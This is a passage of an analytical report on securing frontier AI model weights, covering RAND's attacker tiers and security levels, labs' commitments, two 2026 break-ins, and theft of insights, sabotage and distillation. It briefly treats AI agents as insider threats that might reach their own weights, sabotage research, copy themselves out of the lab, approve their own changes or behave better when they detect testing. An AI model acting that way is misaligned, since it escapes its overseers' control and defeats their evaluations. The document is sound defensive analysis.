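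Such an agent doesn't fit on RAND's scale. It may start with legitimate access, like an insider, and run on the lab's own computers, so its resources are whatever the lab has allowed it to use. It can be better than most syndicates at exploiting software, but it can't physically get past a guard. A column for agents would be high on some rows and near zero on others, which would break the rule that each tier includes the abilities of the ones below. The column should therefore stand beside the five tiers instead of between two of them.

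RAND's questions also assume that the attacker wants the weights. An assessment of an AI agent should start by estimating how often it would try to reach them. Suppose a lab runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and one in a million turns into an attempt. The lab would face an attempt every ten days on average. If the attempts were independent, even a 1 percent chance of success for each would give about a 31 percent chance of at least one success in a year. They probably wouldn't be independent, since copies of one model tend to behave similarly and face the same controls.

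For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts which security work deserves attention. Studying how AI systems might attack the infrastructure they run on ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI labs, and they disclose that the recommendations could benefit the company.

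A lab can study its own AI agent more easily than any other attacker, because it can run the agent thousands of times in a closed test and count how often it attempts an attack. The count will be too low if the agent behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. It will also be out of date as soon as the lab trains a new model.

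## Turning the ranking into defences

RAND turns the scores into defences by assigning each defence to the lowest security level whose attacker tier scores above 1 on the route it protects against. A score above 1 means a chance of success above 20 percent. SL1 therefore needs defences against every route open to an amateur, SL2 adds the further routes open to a lone professional, and so on up to SL5.

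### Four routes through the rule

| Route | Scores, OC1 to OC5 | Level where a defence first belongs | Related measures at that level | Stronger measures at later levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | SL1 | Multifactor authentication, basic training | Hardware keys for sensitive actions, email security tools (SL2) |
| Individual zero-days | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | SL2 | Secure development standards, rewards for reporting flaws | Two independent layers of security (SL3) |
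| ML supply-chain compromise | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | SL2 | Review of suppliers' security | An inventory of all software (SL3) |
| Bribery | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | SL3 | An insider-threat programme, approval by several people | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave (SL4) |

The zero-day row shows that the rule determines where a defence starts, but not whether it is strong enough. The measures at SL2 mostly reduce the number of flaws in a lab's software. A second layer of security still helps after an attacker has found a flaw, but RAND doesn't require one until SL3, where it tells labs to assume that attackers may have zero-days. A lab that stops at SL2 can therefore satisfy the rule and still suffer serious losses if an attacker finds one useful flaw.

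RAND uses judgement in applying the rule. For example, it asks companies at SL1 to check that software is reputable before they use it, although amateurs score 1 on every supply-chain route. Introducing such an easy check early seems sensible, whatever the score. RAND also adjusted the levels in repeated consultations with experts, partly because measures affect each other and some will fail.

### What a 20 percent threshold ignores

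A route that works 19 percent of the time gets a 1, so the rule doesn't require a defence against it at that level. But repeated attempts can raise the chance that at least one succeeds, so the threshold is too high for any attacker who can keep trying, or for a tier with many attackers.

The rule treats a 21 percent chance and a 95 percent chance the same, because both are above the threshold. It also doesn't account for what a defence costs or how much harm the attacker could do, and it doesn't help a team choose between two SL2 measures.

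The rule also makes some disagreements about scores matter much more than others. Raising the lone professional's score for zero-days from 2 to 3 would change nothing, because the defence already belongs in SL2. Raising that attacker's score for bribery from 1 to 2, which seems fair for an average tech company, would move the first defences against bribery from SL3 to SL2. Raising the syndicates' score for candidate placement from 1 to 2 would move the first defences against false applicants from SL4 to SL3. Limited time for expert interviews is therefore best spent on the scores that could be either a 1 or a 2.

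RAND seems aware of the problem with bribery. It warns that SL2 leaves out insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

### The five levels

The number of routes in this table comes from applying the rule to the published scores.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Routes added | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 10 | Access logs, regular updates, commercial security software |
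| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals | 5 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Syndicates and insiders | 14 | A restricted software interface to the weights, constant testing by outside experts |
| SL4 | Most standard state operations | 8 | Isolated storage for the weights, hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Top-priority state operations | 1 | Facilities, hardware and staffing that a lab must plan years ahead |

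Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL5 covers only one more attack route than SL4, because a standard state operation can already use nearly all of them. The extra work at SL5 goes into stopping a much stronger attacker on the same routes.

The SL4 hardware limit on outgoing data, for example, works however the attacker got in. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte per second. Copying them would take about 23 days, even if the thief could use the whole connection. If the lab has a 10 percent chance per day of noticing, the thief has about a 9 percent chance of finishing unnoticed. Compressing the weights would shorten the copying time, so the lab has to allow for compression when it sets the limit.

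The matrix can't confirm that a security level stops the attackers it is meant to stop, because its scores describe attacks on a company at SL1. RAND's 2024 report has no second matrix for a company at SL3. To check whether SL3 stops a syndicate, someone would have to score the routes again for such a company, or hire a team with a syndicate's resources to attack one.

### From a list of measures to a standard

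RAND said its 2024 levels were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. An auditor would struggle to test a requirement such as "supply chain security is commensurate with the organization's security".

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, is closer to a checklist. It contains 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for US government systems. RAND designed them for labs to introduce step by step within six to 12 months, or 22 to 44 a month. The list is not unusually long if RAND counts controls the way NIST does, since NIST's baseline for federal systems of moderate importance has 287.

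The controls address 31 "high-feasibility" routes, but RAND's summary gives no rule for choosing them. The threshold rule can't produce that number from the 2024 scores, because only 29 routes score above 1 for OC3. A stricter definition of "high" would produce fewer, since 19 routes score at least 3 and 13 score at least 4. RAND may have raised some scores, added routes or split existing ones. Candidate placement would be a natural addition after the North Korean cases. A lab that built its plans on the 2024 table should check its list against the 31 for gaps.

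*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers the top level. It lists 43 controls in ten families, which also build on SP 800-53. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the standard, aims for protection against major states by 2028 or 2029. The standard has far fewer controls than SL3 because this early version concentrates on buildings, hardware and workforce, which take years to arrange, so the number of controls doesn't show how strict a standard is.

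The project involves more than 50 people and organisations, including decision-makers at AI labs, chip suppliers and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It aims to let labs activate SL5 within six months of choosing to do so (SL5 Task Force, 2026).

Preparing in advance is much better than starting from nothing, but a six-month delay is risky. An OC5 operation can last for years, so the attackers may already be inside when the lab decides to act. If a lab waits until a model has proved dangerous, it will spend the next six months protecting that model with weaker defences, unless it takes the model offline.

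### What the labs have promised

The three best-known frontier labs describe their security goals differently, which makes the goals hard to compare. The table covers Anthropic's ASL-3 standard (activated in May 2025), Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) and OpenAI's framework (April 2025).

| Lab | Attackers it planned for | Attackers it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and states' untargeted campaigns | States that specifically target Anthropic, sophisticated insiders, and a few other groups with state-level resources |
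| Google DeepMind | SL2 for models that could greatly help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that speed up AI research, SL4 for models that automate it | At SL2, syndicates, insiders and states. At SL4, top-priority state operations |
| OpenAI | A list of security measures for highly capable models, without a list of attackers | Nobody by name |

Anthropic's standard covers only part of OC3, since it includes criminal gangs but not the most capable insiders. This is another reason to split the OC3 column in two. A reader who assumed the standard was equivalent to SL3 would overestimate its protection against a senior researcher who wants to steal the weights.

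SL2 seems too low for a model that could greatly help with cyberattacks. Criminal syndicates would have an obvious use for such a model, and SL2 doesn't require defences against any of the attacks that first become possible at their tier. Google DeepMind may well have better security than its framework recommends, but outsiders can't rely on security it hasn't promised.

OpenAI's approach is the most open to interpretation. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company's security programme protects against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, according to The Indian Express. This statement describes the programme's purpose, but not how likely it is to stop any of these attackers.

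None of the three documents contains a commitment to stop a top-priority operation by a major state. This is probably honest, since a lab can hardly do that without government help. An explicit exclusion is also more useful to policymakers than a vague promise, because they can see which attackers nobody has committed to stopping.

A voluntary promise can also change. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* reports that Anthropic pointed to competitive pressure when it weakened its safety commitments in 2026. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American compliance regimes in fields such as nuclear power and health care, and compared four ways to make AI developers more secure:

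| Approach | How it would work | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Inspections, government break-in tests, and power to suspend operations | High | High |
| Government purchasing | Only approved developers can sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Companies join voluntarily and accept outside audits | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Companies and government share information and expertise | Low | Low |

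These ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried any of the approaches on frontier labs at full scale. But certification alone seems unlikely to produce SL4, because the companies would have to vote for expensive rules that slow them down while competitors outside the scheme carry on as before.

### Whether real labs resemble the assumed victim

RAND's scores assume a company at SL1. Real labs probably secure their weights much better than that, but some of their everyday systems look much more like those of an SL1 company.

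Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters staff had raised concerns about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. According to The Indian Express, some of those who complained to leaders and the board concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. The company kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and the chat service Slack. Three of the sources also said it hadn't regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the isolated environments where it tests new models. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

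OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, restricts access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly. In August 2026 it reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improving its security infrastructure, according to one of the sources. That is a large commitment, but it also suggests the company found a lot to fix.

Anonymous former employees can have grudges, and some of these complaints are years old, but named former employees have given similar warnings. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that leading labs treat security "as an afterthought". David Robinson, who worked on OpenAI's safety team until September 2026, blamed competition, the difficulty of containing capable AI agents and the low prestige of cybersecurity compared with alignment research. Nelson relays Robinson's explanation, from a Vox article,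 in *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Shows How Easily America's AI Secrets Could Slip Out*.

TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report whose authors heard from several researchers that lab security had improved somewhat over the previous year but was still completely inadequate against states. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major labs assume China has probably already got in. This is weak evidence that China has done so, because it is hearsay and assuming the worst is part of a security expert's job.

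The labs have also recruited people an average company wouldn't. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that OpenAI has a former director of the National Security Agency on its board. Anthropic has added a former deputy director of the CIA to its national security advisory council, and both labs have advertised for staff who can track spies or other advanced attackers. These appointments and job adverts show that the labs take the threat from states seriously, but not how well their defences work.

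### Two break-ins by outsiders

Two break-ins that became public in autumn 2026 are better evidence than opinion. Plumb (2026) reports in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that in one of them, researchers at the security start-up Hacktron got from a flaw in OpenAI's community forum to its main internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help combine two serious flaws and take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One employee's account for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then gave them access to the repository. They submitted one harmless proposed change and stopped, without reading the source code.

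The Indian Express reports that three researchers did this in July. If they worked eight hours a day, they spent at most nine person-days, or about 0.04 person-years. That falls between the figures for an amateur and a lone professional, though the researchers were far more skilled than an amateur. A lone professional with AI help might therefore manage something similar within several weeks. But this is only one success, and nobody knows how many other teams tried and failed.

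Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former US government staff, broke into Anthropic's systems while taking part in the company's programme for reporting flaws. Its human researchers tried for a few days and failed, but its AI agents then got in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. Cathedral said employees had discussed sensitive details of Anthropic's models in some of the Slack channels.

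Anthropic confirmed that the intruders had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they hadn't accessed source code or weights. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

The two companies disagree about what the break-in means. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report, Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI start-up Cognition, reviewed the findings, called them serious and thought they revealed a gap in how Anthropic deals with outside software suppliers. Cathedral sells security services, so it benefits if the break-in seems alarming, but Anthropic has an equally clear interest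 in reassuring people.

Neither break-in shows that the weights were out of reach. Hacktron stopped on purpose, and Cathedral was taking part in a programme with rules. An attacker who wanted the weights would have used the stolen access to look for more powerful accounts. By RAND's definition, the access to OpenAI probably counts as a success, because employee accounts connected to code, email and chat could help an attacker advance. The access to Anthropic is a less clear case because it covered mainly business systems, though an attacker could use internal messages to choose whom to deceive next.

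A lab should therefore use two sets of scores. For forums, chat, sales software and ordinary laptops, the 2024 scores seem about right, or slightly low now that attackers use AI. Many of the scores are probably too high for the systems that hold the weights, provided the lab really isolates those systems. The connection between the two groups of systems is the most important thing to test.

### The ranking for other assets

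The break-ins look much worse if the attacker wants something other than weights.

| What the attacker wants | What has to leave the lab | Routes that become more important | Defence that becomes less useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic insights | A few sentences or pages | Talkative or former employees, internal chat, eavesdropping | Limits on output |
| Sabotage | Nothing | Outside code, the ML supply chain, insiders who can change code or data | Limits on output |
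| An imitation of the model | Answers that the lab sells | Paid accounts | Most protection against break-ins |

### Insights

A former OpenAI researcher told Vox that internal messages like those at Anthropic can reveal how a company trains its models, according to Lebanon24, a Lebanese news site. In a similar case in 2023, an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, The Indian Express reports. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. Access to channels that every employee can read may therefore be enough for a thief who wants insights.

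Such details can be valuable. "Algorithmic progress in language models" reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, stealing a technique that halves the computing power needed for training would save a competitor about eight months of algorithmic progress.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the main defence for insights. At the top two levels, a lab might also have to restrict researchers' travel and conversations. These restrictions would be a serious burden for companies whose researchers expect to discuss ideas freely, and could make those researchers less productive or drive them away.

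A lab can choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that considers its weights the likelier target and chooses level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. Level 2 would leave the insights without an insider-threat programme, since those start at level 3, yet the study's experts considered human sources the main danger to insights.

### Sabotage

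A saboteur might want to slow a competitor down or plant hidden behaviour in a model. RAND's matrix leaves out such attacks, but the SL5 Task Force's *threat model* covers tampering as well as theft. It also treats AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab as a kind of insider.

A saboteur doesn't have to get the files out, which is the hardest step for a thief. In the earlier invented example, a syndicate had a 43 percent chance of reaching the weights but only a 13 percent chance of stealing them, because it usually failed at that step. If a saboteur with the same chance of reaching the weights then had a 60 percent chance of making an unnoticed harmful change, its overall chance of success would be 26 percent, twice the thief's.

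An intruder's ability to change things therefore matters more here than their ability to read them. Hacktron's researchers submitted only a proposed change, and a company can require someone else to approve a proposal before it takes effect. This review does little to stop someone who only wants to read the code, but it is one of the best defences against sabotage. It works less well if reviewers approve hundreds of changes a day without looking closely, or if an AI agent can approve its own work.

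### Copying through the front door

An attacker can train a copy of a model on the model's answers, which is called model distillation. The copy doesn't contain the original weights and is usually weaker, but it can still have valuable abilities. The attacker only needs to be a customer. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission on China, notes that AI developers' business models often depend on providing access on an extreme scale.

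Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges. RAND's SL3 measures include a limit on how much one set of credentials can be used, but a limit low enough to stop this campaign would also have annoyed many ordinary customers. Looking for accounts that behave alike seems more promising.

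Labs also try to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training. OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a flaw that let researchers recover this reasoning from encrypted data produced by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Transformer reports evidence that Chinese companies used American models' reasoning to improve Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, although the researchers who found the evidence called it "suggestive but inconclusive".

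A lab can prevent this kind of copying by not selling access to its best model. But Lohn argues that keeping Anthropic's Mythos off the open market gave China another reason to steal it, because China couldn't try it out. A lab that withholds a model should therefore expect more attempts to steal the weights and have the stronger defences in place before it announces what the model can do.
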